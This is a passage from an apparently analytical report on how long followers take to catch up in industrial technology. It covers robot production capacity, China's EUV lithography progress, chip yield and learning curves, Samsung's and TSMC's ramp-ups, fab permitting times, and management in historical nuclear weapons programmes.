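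Denain and Rivière also estimated that making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, roughly 40,000 construction workers, and between 40,000 and 120,000 people to run the plants. Firms could train most of the operators during construction. With enough crews and equipment, they could also build all 20 factories at the same time, which might not take much longer than building one.

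Parts might then run short. The scarcest are high-precision *reducers*, the gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them. Manufacturers make about three million planetary reducers, one of the main types, each year. The design that Denain and Rivière considered uses six, so if every one went into a humanoid, a year's supply would be enough for 500,000 robots, about 30 times the number built in 2025. Cameras, batteries and bearings are far from such a limit.

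The reducer shortage should be temporary. Makers need to hold tolerances of micrometres, but they don't need cleanrooms, and several firms already know how to make reducers. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand, and think it could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold with one. In their example, demand surges at the end of 2027, and the industry spends much of 2028 building capacity. By the end of 2030, it could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively.

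All these estimates assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run everything. Denain and Rivière mostly set aside robots that help to build more robots, and they did not model a superintelligent AI directing the work. Their estimates therefore describe the delay that such an AI would start from, but give little indication of how much of it would remain.

### When nobody will sell the machine

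A firm short of reducers can order more and wait, but China's chipmakers have no supplier for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Each machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce a plasma that emits extreme ultraviolet light, which mirrors then focus. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm that has made these machines commercially. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has blocked their export to China since 2019, and ASML has never sold one to a Chinese customer.

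A chipmaker in Taiwan can order the machine it needs and get a delivery date. China now has to catch up in making the machine as well as the chips, which means understanding the designs and developing suppliers.

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports, largely from anonymous sources, that a team including former ASML engineers completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's most advanced machine is about the size of a school bus. By December 2025 it was generating extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

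In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described China's EUV machine as a prototype that had produced no chips. In October, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a separate EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts. The company says 90% of the components are domestic and expects to commercialize the light source in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that its performance falls far short of commercial requirements and that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within a decade.

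These announcements warrant some skepticism. Experts told Jo that China may be publicizing prototypes to persuade other countries to lift export controls, and that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, recalled the excitement over an earlier Chinese lithography machine. Years later, he still had not heard of it reaching mass production.

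The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026) uses ASML's history to estimate in two ways when China might produce 5-nanometre chips with its own EUV machines. The first method uses the time the whole industry took to develop EUV. Commercial work began in 1997, and TSMC used EUV to produce 5-nanometre chips 23 years later, in 2020. Counting 23 years from 2015, when a Chinese industrial plan made EUV a goal, gives 2038. Counting from 2021, when serious development began, gives 2044. The second method matches the Shenzhen prototype to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. ASML's customers needed another 12 to 14 years to reach 5-nanometre production, so the same interval from 2025 gives 2037 to 2039.

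| Source of the date | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Government target, in Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, in Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex, in Jo | Commercial light source | 2029–2031 |
| Experts, in Jo | Viable EUV machine | Probably not before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project, from ASML's history | Large-scale 5-nanometre production | 2037–2044 |

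Much of the apparent disagreement comes from using different milestones. China could make its first working chips in 2030 and still need most of another decade to make them in quantity. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines came in 2019.

The dates taken from ASML's history assume that a follower needs as long as the pioneer did. Applying Mansfield's 70% ratio of imitation time to innovation time would cut the 23 years to about 16 and the 12 to 14 years to between 8 and 10, which would move the range to 2031–2037. The adjustment is crude because the ratio comes from far simpler products. The earliest date also looks doubtful because it counts from a government plan rather than from the start of serious work.

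China is also still catching up on the previous generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most advanced of these, immersion machines, sharpen the pattern by passing the light through a layer of water. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, has begun producing the first Chinese ones. The plan was to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while James puts ASML's output at 130 machines a year. The new machines still need testing. Shortly before production began, the AI Futures Project expected Chinese immersion machines to be making 7-nanometre chips on a large scale between 2032 and 2038.

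Analysts disagree about how far behind China is. A UBS analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* put China's lithography industry at about ASML's 2004 level. Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative* compares the best Chinese DUV machine with one that ASML designed in 2008. This four-year difference is large for forecasts that depend on matching China's position to a date in ASML's past.

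### How much of China's delay is a lack of knowledge

Reuters' sources said the Shenzhen prototype lagged behind ASML's machines largely because of its optics. ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, which makes them in a subsidiary that works only with ASML. Each mirror takes months to make. A Chinese institute integrated the light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement.

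An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on a network of 5,100 suppliers. The Shenzhen team salvaged components from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand and used restricted parts from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. These parts were enough for one prototype, but salvage can't support a production line. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output power and long-term stability as the main engineering challenges for Langdao Silex's light source. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that a light source alone is not a lithography machine. The source, mirrors, moving stages and software still have to work together for thousands of wafers.

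Coming second has helped China most in acquiring knowledge. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before it settled on tin, and China can skip that step. Decades of EUV research are public, and China acquired unpublished know-how by hiring people who had it. Signing bonuses for chip experts working abroad started at three to five million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and Reuters' sources said that copying ASML's EUV machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera over each desk records their work, apparently to document tacit knowledge.

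Missing knowledge may still be slowing China down. In a 2021 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, seven industry experts named people with technical know-how as the most important bottleneck in China's production of chipmaking equipment. They weighted it about as heavily as investment, blueprints and access to inspection equipment combined. The sample was tiny, and the experts answered before the prototype existed. But lacking a part often means lacking the knowledge to make it. Zeiss won't sell China a mirror, so a Chinese institute has to learn to make one, and each attempt may take months. Some of that time goes to working out what to do and some to physical work, and Reuters' sources did not say how much goes to each.

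China's progress with other equipment suggests that being cut off from a supplier doesn't always cause a long delay. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that between 2019 and 2024 Chinese firms gained eight percentage points of market share in machines that polish wafers and another eight in machines that etch them with gas. Lithography, the most complex category, remained a critical constraint.

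The longest wait may come after a toolmaker has a working machine, because many faults can be found and fixed only when a chipmaker runs real wafers through it. A TSMC director described his company and ASML as "one team" during the development of EUV. Chinese chipmakers have had little reason to give domestic toolmakers the same help, because fabs that can get ASML machines produce more good chips with them. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, long the country's leading lithography firm, built a prototype DUV machine for 90-nanometre chips in 2011 and has sold almost none since.

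## Time spent raising yield and output

VerWey's 22-month average for building a chip plant covers only the time up to first production, when much of the output may be scrap. The owner still has to raise the *yield* (the share of units started that come out working) and bring the plant up to its planned volume. A firm that already runs the same process elsewhere may need about a year for this. The Korean company Hyundai entered the memory-chip business in 1983 with no background in electronics and did not make a profit until 1988.

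### Why a finished plant makes bad chips

A chip passes through so many steps that even rare faults add up. Making the most advanced chips takes more than 1,000 steps, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install*. If each of 1,000 steps ruins one chip in 1,000, only 37% of chips survive. For 90% to survive, each step can ruin only about one chip in 10,000. A fault that rare is hard to notice until the plant has made tens of thousands of chips, so tests on a newly installed machine can easily miss it.

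Engineers often summarize these faults as a *defect density*, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer. If defects land at random and a single one ruins a chip, the yield is:

**Y = exp(−A × D)**

Here *A* is the chip area and *D* is the defect density, so *A* × *D* is the average number of defects per chip. The formula gives the share of chips with none. At two defects per square centimetre, 1 cm² chips average two defects each, but about 14% have none because some defects land on chips that already have one. Cutting the density to 0.2 raises the yield to 82%.

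| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of a 4 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 37% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 67% |

A wafer costs about the same to process no matter how many of its chips work. If processing costs $6,000 and the wafer holds 600 chips of 1 cm², each good chip costs $74 at the highest defect density in the table and $12 at a density of 0.2. A follower whose process causes more defects can make working chips but can't match the leader's price.

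The formula also shows why a firm might shrink its chips. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) reports that three versions of a Samsung chip that stored 16 million bits measured 126.7 square millimetres in 1991, 93 in 1993 and 60 at the end of 1995. At a constant density of, say, 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the yield would rise from 53% to 63% and then 74%. More chips would also fit on each wafer, so the number of good chips per wafer would nearly triple without any reduction in defect density.

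The real gain was smaller. Samsung's productivity rose by 60% between the second and third versions, and fitting more chips on each wafer would account for 55% on its own. Better yields therefore seem to have added little, perhaps because yields were already high or because smaller specks of dust could ruin the finer patterns.

Real plants depart from the formula in other ways. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched than if they were scattered at random. Memory chips carry spare cells that can replace faulty ones. An error in the design can ruin every chip on the wafer, however clean the plant is.

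### How long one learning cycle takes

Each round of changing the process and testing the result is a *learning cycle*. Suppose chips near the edge of the wafer keep failing their final test. An engineer suspects one etching step runs too long there, and shortens it. The plant then sends a *lot*, a batch of wafers that travel together, through the whole process with the new setting. If the edge chips work, the plant adopts the change. If they still fail, the engineer has to find another possible cause and test a fix on another lot.

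Most of that cycle is spent waiting for wafers to be processed. If a wafer takes 12 weeks to go through 1,000 steps, each step takes about two hours on average, including time in queues. Testing and analysis take another week, so the plant can complete four 13-week cycles a year. Even instant testing and analysis would shorten each cycle by only one week.

Choosing better changes would save much more time than speeding up analysis. In a hypothetical plant where each three-month cycle removes 30% of the remaining defects, cutting defect density from 2 to 0.2 takes seven cycles, or 21 months. If each cycle removed half of the remaining defects, it would take four cycles, or a year. With 30% removed per cycle, instant analysis alone would save only seven weeks.

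Plants can work around the 12-week wait by starting many lots without waiting for the first to finish, and giving each a different setting. This works well when engineers have several possible causes to test, but not when the result of one trial determines what to try next. Shin reports that other chipmakers usually investigated the most likely cause of a problem first and moved to the next only if they found nothing. Samsung would narrow the causes to, say, five areas and investigate them all together. With five equally likely causes and 13 weeks for each test, checking them one by one would take 39 weeks on average, against 13 for checking them together. Testing them together uses more wafers and machine time.

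A plant can also run only the steps it wants to test. To test the etching change, it could coat a blank wafer with one layer, etch it and examine the edge within days. But such a short run can't show how the change affects a layer added 200 steps later. If short runs cut four of the invented plant's seven cycles to three weeks each and the other three still took 13 weeks each, the total would fall from 21 months to about 12.

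Measuring wafers between steps, known as *in-line measurement*, lets engineers catch some faults early. If an inspection after step 300 finds particles, engineers don't have to wait until step 1,000 to learn that something is wrong. But inspecting a half-made chip can't show that the finished circuit will work, so the plant still has to run wafers through every step to confirm its fixes.

Samsung moved much of this work ahead of mass production. According to Shin, chipmakers normally learned a new product's yield only once they were producing it in volume, but Samsung developed a way to estimate it on pilot lines. When the company opened its first line for 12-inch wafers in 2001, the initial full production run had a yield approaching 80%, which the industry had thought inconceivable. The ramp looked almost instant because Samsung had been running pilot facilities for these wafers since early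 1997. Much of Shin's account rests on interviews with Samsung officials and on company data, so it may overstate how well the firm's methods worked.

### Whether practice alone lowers costs

Production experience often appears in the data as a steady fall in cost. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how the labour needed for each airframe declined as a factory built more of them. By *Wright's law*, unit cost falls by a fixed share with every doubling of cumulative output:

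**cost of unit n = cost of unit 1 × n^(−b)**

Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−*b*), so a larger exponent *b* means a faster decline. If the cost falls 20% with each doubling and the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the thousandth about $11.

At a constant rate of output, each doubling of cumulative output takes twice as long as the one before. A plant making 1,000 units a month doubles its cumulative output in its second month, but needs all of its second year to double the total from its first. The savings that come with each doubling therefore arrive quickly at first, then more slowly unless the plant is made much larger.

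The law doesn't explain why costs fall, and the reason matters for a follower. If costs fall simply because workers repeat the job, a follower has to build up its own production experience to lower them. If they fall because of new machinery or engineering work, money or better analysis could help a follower lower them faster.

The Liberty ships became a standard example of learning through repetition. American yards built more than 2,700 of these cargo ships to a common design during the Second World War, and the labour needed for each fell sharply. The economist Peter Thompson later re-examined the records and found that labour fell partly because the yards had added equipment and built worse ships over time. Learning still contributed, but less than earlier researchers had thought.

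Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used data from the National Archives and found much less forgetting, possibly none, than earlier researchers, who had concluded that the yards quickly forgot what they had learned. This is encouraging for a follower that has to pause production, although one wartime industry is limited evidence for a general rule.

Other wartime evidence points to a similar mixture. Kazuhiro Mishina studied learning in Boeing's B-17 bomber programme partly because it was too short for general technological progress to distort the data. Across American military production, however, experience seems to explain only about half of the fall in costs, and a trend over time explains the rest. Yet some learning happens without new machinery. At the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, output per hour rose by about 2% a year for 15 years, or roughly 35%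 in total, with no new investment.

The best evidence for chips comes from *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998), in which Hatch and Mowery found that the learning curve came from deliberate efforts to improve yields and reduce costs, and was not an incidental by-product of volume. A plant that processed many wafers without studying its failures would presumably learn little.

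Hatch and Mowery also found that some of this knowledge applies only where engineers developed the process, and is lost when the process moves. Many chip processes start in a development facility and then move to a factory. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 2001) found that success depends on replicating complex routines within the firm. One response is "Copy Exactly", a policy of reproducing the original plant's equipment and settings as closely as possible, even where nobody knows whether a detail matters. Mowery discussed the policy at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002). A follower without access to the original plant can't copy it this way.

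### What shortens the wait in memory-chip plants

Salomon and Martin (2008), in *Learning, Knowledge Transfer, and Technology Implementation Performance*, studied what determines how long firms take to build a memory-chip plant and ramp up its operations. Both the firm's own experience and the industry's were associated with shorter times. Projects abroad took longer, as did those that pushed the technological frontier. Competition from rivals with superior technology was also associated with shorter times, but only up to a point.

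A typical follower has little experience of its own, but it has other advantages. Its industry has plenty of experience, its first product can be behind the frontier, and superior rivals push it to move faster. These advantages are associated with faster progress, but the associations don't prove that more experience would speed up a particular plant, because experienced firms may also choose better sites or simpler projects.

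### Samsung's entry into memory chips

Samsung had most of the advantages a newcomer could have. It was already making consumer electronics and simpler semiconductors when its chairman, Lee Byung-chul, decided in February 1983 to invest heavily in memory chips. Lee had spent part of 1982 consulting experts in the United States, Japan and Korea, according to Okuyama's *半導体の歴史*, a Japanese history of the industry. In March 1983 Samsung gave itself one year to complete its first production line.

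Samsung's target was a 64K DRAM, a memory chip storing about 64,000 bits. Kim (1997), in *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics*, reports that Samsung licensed the technology from Micron, an American company, and had developed a chip by November 1983. Song (2000), in *Technological Catching-Up of Korea and Taiwan In the Global Semiconductor Industry*, says Samsung's Silicon Valley laboratory played a key role in absorbing the design and production process within six months of the announcement. The laboratory had hired engineers from IBM, Intel and other American firms, who brought tacit knowledge that Samsung lacked.

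Samsung built the plant while this work was under way. Construction took six months, when two to three years was standard, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*. IMD's *Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd. (B)* (2000), a business-school case study, says only that it took less than a year. Even a full year would be well below VerWey's averages for later, more complicated fabs. Samsung began exporting 64K chips to the United States in autumn 1984, about 20 months after Lee's decision.

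By then the leaders had moved on to newer chips. According to Asia Business Daily, the 64K chip cut Samsung's technological lag from ten years to four. The later figures come from *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009), an unsigned blog post, and the entry for the 16M chip comes from Shin.

| Chip | Samsung's position |
|---|---|
| 64K | 4 years behind |
| 256K | 2 years behind |
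| 1M | 1 year behind |
| 4M | 6 months behind |
| 16M | First to mass-produce it, in 1991 |
| 256M | First to develop it, in 1994 |

Samsung's exact lags are uncertain. The blog post dates its first working 1M chip to July 1986, while Kim dates the chip's development to 1985, and that difference is about as large as the lag. It is much clearer that Samsung was catching up, because it became the largest DRAM producer in 1992. Its catch-up delay was nine months, 20 months or nine years, depending on the milestone.

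Samsung closed the gap partly by developing more than one generation of chip at a time. A new generation of memory chips appeared every three to four years, so a firm that finished copying the current chip would find the leader already selling the next. Shin describes how Japanese firms had avoided this problem in the late 1970s by developing the current chip and its successor together. Samsung did the same with the 4M and 16M chips.

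Samsung also moved faster from development to mass production, taking two years while the established firms took three. Toshiba, however, had a working 16M sample slightly before Samsung in 1989, and its sample ran much faster. Toshiba and NEC had already lost time on the 4M chip because they dug memory cells into the wafer's surface. Yields fell, and they had to switch to stacking the cells above the surface, the method Samsung had chosen.

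Samsung could buy almost everything it needed. Korea still imported 97% of its chipmaking equipment in 1989, according to Shin. Song says Samsung was an early buyer of machines for larger wafers, and the machines' makers gave it full technical support to prove that they could deliver good yields. Chinese firms trying to make chips without access to ASML's best machines do not get this support.

Hyundai took the same route but progressed more slowly. It entered the business in the same year, set up a Silicon Valley laboratory, and also belonged to a rich industrial group. But it first chose SRAMs, a more difficult kind of memory, and a faulty design kept its yield unsatisfactory until the end of 1985. It then licensed designs from Vitelic, a small American company, and its yield on 256K chips stayed below 30%. Kim reports that Hyundai improved after it began making 256K chips for Texas Instruments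 in 1986, which gave it access to process know-how. By 1988 it had the best yield of the Korean chipmakers.

The comparison with Hyundai suggests that choosing a sound design saved Samsung more time than any improvement to its production line could have. Hyundai's engineers spent many learning cycles on designs unsuitable for mass production. The comparison is imperfect because Samsung also had earlier experience with semiconductors. Samsung's speed was also expensive, as its memory business lost money for seven years in a row.

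### TSMC's plants in Arizona

TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, knew far more when it began its Arizona project than Samsung did in 1983. It was transferring processes it already ran in Taiwan, so its experience gives some idea of how long it takes to raise yield and output when the owner understands the product and can send its own staff.

The first delays at TSMC's Arizona site came before it began raising output. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) reports that TSMC postponed full production at its first plant there from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. Once the plant was making chips, its early yields were higher than those in Taiwan. TSMC's *YED*, a job advertisement for a yield engineer, says operations began in the fourth quarter of 2024. The early yields suggest that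 little knowledge was lost in the move, though they don't show how quickly the plant reached its planned volume.

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, reported in 2026 that TSMC had sent more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers to Arizona on three-year assignments. It also cited a Taiwanese report that the plant there was ahead of expectations and that mass production had succeeded on the first try.

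TSMC has since finished building its second Arizona plant and expects volume production in the second half of 2027, according to TrendForce. The original target was 2026. EMSNow reports that TSMC planned to start installing equipment between July and September 2026, which would leave roughly 10 to 17 months before volume production. Once the tools are in place, qualifying the lines and ramping up output can take up to a year, and longer for more advanced chips. Even a company that already makes the same chips elsewhere therefore has to allow about a year between receiving its machines and producing in volume.

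Many of the Taiwanese engineers at the first plant are nearing the end of their assignments, and the area still has few experienced chip workers. The engineers' departure may soon be a harder test of how well local staff have learned the work, though TSMC may ask some engineers to stay.

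## Time lost to organization, finance and politics

TSMC's one-year postponement in Arizona was an institutional delay, because the project lacked workers to install the equipment. Most institutional delays are harder to identify. The best figures are for chip plants, which take about 19 months from design to completion in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Bad management can probably delay a project by far more than the difference between the two, but the evidence comes mainly from 17 attempts to build nuclear weapons, and scholars disagree about how to interpret it.

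### Four delays and how to observe them

Institutions can delay a project by keeping it waiting for money or permits before it starts, by making bad decisions during the work, and by taking away its people or lowering its priority.

| Delay | Traces in the records | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a decision to start | A long gap between the first working example elsewhere and the first funded order | Nobody may have needed the product yet |
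| Waiting for money or permits | Dates of applications, approvals and payments; a ready site standing idle | Engineers may still be finishing the design |
| Slow or wrong decisions | Reversed orders, repeated work, similar projects that went faster | The result looks like a technical failure |
| Loss of staff or priority | Resignations, transfers, materials sent elsewhere | People may leave because the project is already failing |

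The wait for a decision comes before the catch-up delay begins, but it can be the longest wait of all.

Another reason a shortage of money is hard to measure is that it often ends a project instead of lengthening it. Samsung lost money on memory chips for seven years, and a firm without its other businesses might have given up partway through, leaving no delay to measure.

### The wait before anyone starts

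Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, produced the best-known estimate of how long countries take to adopt new technologies, an average lag of 45 years. They inferred the starting dates from the growth of each technology's use rather than from records, as they explained in an earlier draft with the same title (Comin and Hobijn, 2008). Use tends to grow fast when a technology first arrives and more slowly later. If growth is still slowing sharply in one country when it has already steadied in another, the first country probably started later.

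For steam and motor merchant ships, this method gives starting dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The lags from the first American steamboat patent, in 1788, range from 25 to 171 years. The dates are rough. The fitted curve explains only 14% of the variation in Japan's tonnage, because the Second World War destroyed almost all of its merchant fleet.

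Institutions do not explain all of a lag like Nigeria's 171 years. Nigeria did not exist as a single territory until 1914 and was a British colony until 1960, so for most of that time it had no government of its own to make decisions. The lag also measures the use of ships, which a country can buy quickly, rather than the ability to build them. Other technologies on the list need things that a poor country lacks for reasons besides bad government. An MRI scanner, for example, is of little use without a hospital, a steady power supply and someone who can read the images. *How do new technologies diffuse* also lists skills, infrastructure and access to finance among the influences on adoption.

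Differences between countries may be a clue to how much national institutions matter, since weak courts, banks and ministries should slow down most technologies in a country. Comin and Hobijn attributed 18% of the variation in lags directly to the country and 54% to the technology. In the newer study, which covers 31 technologies, the shares are 14% and 44%. But neither country share measures how much of the lag is due to institutions, because both include the effects of income and schooling and leave out obstacles peculiar to one technology, such as a state telephone company that keeps rivals out.

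Countries that changed quickly are more informative. Japan took up steamships about as late as Latin America did, but it adopted later nineteenth-century inventions about as quickly as other rich countries did, and a modern steelmaking process five years sooner. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often took longer than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but adopted newer ones about as fast as the rich countries. Geography can't explain such a change, so people must have been able to shorten much of the wait. Government policy probably helped, though incomes, schools and roads were improving in the same decades.

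Lags have also fallen over time. In the 2008 draft, lags were 4.3 years shorter for each decade later a technology was invented. Some of that fall may come from when the data end. Mobile operators introduced 4G in 2009 and the newer study's data end in 2023, so it could not record a 4G lag longer than 14 years. The average lag of two years also leaves out countries that still had no 4G.

### Permits and construction for chip plants

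The time spent getting permits is better documented than the time spent making decisions. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports a regional comparison by the fab builder Exyte.

| Region | Permits and design (months) | Construction starts | Construction lasts (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14–20 | Month 14 | 24 | 38 |
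| Europe | 10–18 | Month 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 | Month 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Taiwan | 6–13 | Month 6 | 13 | 19 |

An American fab takes 19 months longer to complete than a Taiwanese one. Eight of those extra months come before construction starts and 11 come during it. Even if permits caused all eight months of the delay before construction, an American builder with Taiwanese permits would still need 30 months.

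Exyte puts permits and design in one column, so it is unclear how much of the first eight months permits cause. American engineers may spend longer on drawings and then get permits quickly, or they may finish the drawings early and wait for permits. The totals also use the shortest figure in each range. If the ranges describe different projects, an American fab at the slow end would take 44 months. If they mean that some design or permit work continues after construction starts, 38 months could be right for all American fabs.

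CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* (2022) cites a 2017 report by a White House advisory council, which found that permits took 12 to 18 months for larger American fabs and named the Clean Air Act as the main obstacle. That wait is nearly as long as Exyte's whole period for permits and design, so permits could account for most of the period if engineers designed the plant while waiting.

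Some projects wait much longer for approval. Federal environmental impact statements took an average of four and a half years between 2013 and 2018, but that average covers projects of every kind, and a typical fab can't have needed one if its builders broke ground in month 14. Congress has since exempted certain fabs from federal environmental assessments, but state and local authorities issue most American environmental permits. In Malta, New York, where GlobalFoundries now makes chips, two town boards delayed the site's first development by taking too long over a zoning change.

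Permits can also slow a plant down after it opens, when engineers want to change the process. Oregon lets a plant change its equipment or methods without notifying environmental regulators if its emissions stay below a limit. CSIS cites an estimate that this saved Intel hundreds of business days. A firm that has to ask permission for each change would go through fewer learning cycles a year.

The 11 extra months of construction also have partly institutional causes, though a project's records would show them as building time. Taiwanese crews work around the clock, unlike American crews. Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz also credits experience, saying in a talk reported by Semiconductor Digest that Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what Western ones contain because the builders already know what to do. Faster permits would not change American crews' hours or experience.

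Exyte has a commercial interest in this comparison. Its *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* attributes the slow American projects to complex regulation and a less experienced workforce, then recommends a product Exyte sells, “virtual commissioning”, which is a digital model of the plant. The company knows how long its own projects took but has published only averages.

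It is also unclear when Exyte stops counting. Exyte says it counts to "handover", but Semiconductor Digest says it counts to the start of wafer production. The Taiwanese fabs in VerWey's data took 22 months from the start of construction to first production, compared with Exyte's 13 months for construction, so Exyte probably stops counting before the owner has all the tools working. The differences between regions are more reliable than any single total, provided Exyte used the same end point for every region.

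### How rulers slow down their own scientists

Nuclear weapons projects show how institutional problems other than permitting can cause delays, because permits rarely hold them up and they all have roughly the same goal. The political scientist Jacques Hymans noticed that these projects have become slower even as nuclear knowledge has spread: successful ones took about seven years on average if they began before 1970 and about 17 if they began later. In his 2012 book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, he argues that management is the main reason.

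Hymans argues that a bomb project needs thousands of scientists, engineers and technicians to do careful work, share what they find and admit mistakes, and that a ruler can't get that by giving orders. In his account, good managers speed the project up by giving these people ample resources, clearing obstacles, letting them control how they work, and winning their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Leaders who set technical deadlines, pick the methods and punish bad news slow it down.

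Whether leaders interfere depends on the kind of state they lead, which Hymans describes with two terms from the sociologist Max Weber. In a *legal-rational* state, rules and professional norms discourage leaders from overruling experts. In a *neopatrimonial* state, power is personal, officials expect the ruler to intervene, and loyalty matters more than competence. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans adds that a neopatrimonial ruler who badly wants the bomb will probably meddle more, which can delay it.

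China exploded its first nuclear device in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its target, despite poverty, a famine and Mao Zedong's rule. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and put expertise ahead of political reliability. Nie, who liked to say “As a manager, I am a servant,” protected the scientists from the interference that was normal under Mao.

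The three years may have been decisive. If the project had only kept to its schedule, the test would have come in 1967, a year after Mao launched the Cultural Revolution. Hymans thinks China would then have had no bomb until that decade of upheaval was over. This is speculation, but China's nuclear submarine project did lose its leading scientists and engineers to farm work in those years.

Yugoslavia lost the specialists it needed to build a bomb. Josip Broz Tito began a suspicious nuclear programme in the late 1940s, and from the early 1950s many young Yugoslavs trained in the best Western laboratories. They learned much that a bomb project could use, but also that they could have better careers abroad and that many of the scientists they admired loathed nuclear weapons. Thousands of scientists, engineers and other specialists left. The physicist Ivan Supek stayed and campaigned against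 the bomb. When Tito ordered his people to build one in 1974, after India's first test, the country no longer had the staff to do it.

The contrast suggests that training matters less than whether trained people stay and want to do the work. The comparison can't isolate the effect of management, because China was also far larger than Yugoslavia and had Soviet help in its early years.

### Treaties, poverty and other explanations

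Hymans compared his theory with several rival explanations of why later nuclear weapons projects were slower. The simplest, differences in experience and technical route, explain little. Most countries that began after 1970 had already run a research reactor for years, while the Americans, Soviets and British had been new to the field. Of the nine successful followers, six used plutonium for their first bomb and three used enriched uranium. South Africa, which ran the only fast project begun after 1970, used uranium.

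Export controls and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, do not fully explain the slowdown, because it began some twenty years before they were strictly enforced. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, accepts that they closed the easiest routes to a bomb, but points out that inspections and controls were weak until the 1990s. Inspectors and Western intelligence missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme until after the Gulf War of 1991.

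This argument considers whether the treaty slowed projects down, but the treaty may also have affected which states tried to build nuclear weapons. Hymans himself says that the norm against nuclear weapons has limited their appeal to a few leaders he calls paranoid and power-mad. If most well-run states stopped trying after 1970, the remaining projects would be worse managed on average, and the average delay would rise even if no individual project slowed down. Bad management would still explain why those projects were slow, but the treaty would have helped raise the average by reducing the number of faster projects.

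Weak motivation could explain some of the delays and failures. But Hymans counted only states that had clearly decided to build a bomb, and France was among the quick ones even though several of its prime ministers tried to undo that decision. Poverty is a poor explanation, because the countries that succeeded had a lower average income per person at the start than those that failed. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over ten years without producing any weapons-grade uranium.

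Military attacks on nuclear programs have had mixed effects. Israel's 2007 air raid apparently set Syria back. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's most senior nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was under house arrest. Saddam released him and put him in charge, and the angry scientists set to work on a dedicated weapons project. By Hymans's account, the attack gave Iraq the motivated staff that Saddam had been driving away.

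### What the critics dispute

*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) contains three reviews of Hymans's book and his reply. The reviewers agreed that management matters, but they were less sure how much it matters compared with other factors, or that a country's institutions determine it.

Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, pointed out that the United States built the bomb fastest, even though it scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans used. The Soviet Union was the second fastest, under Stalin, whose regime Fuhrmann considered neopatrimonial. He also thought Hymans had dismissed motivation too quickly, since the Americans were fighting a world war.

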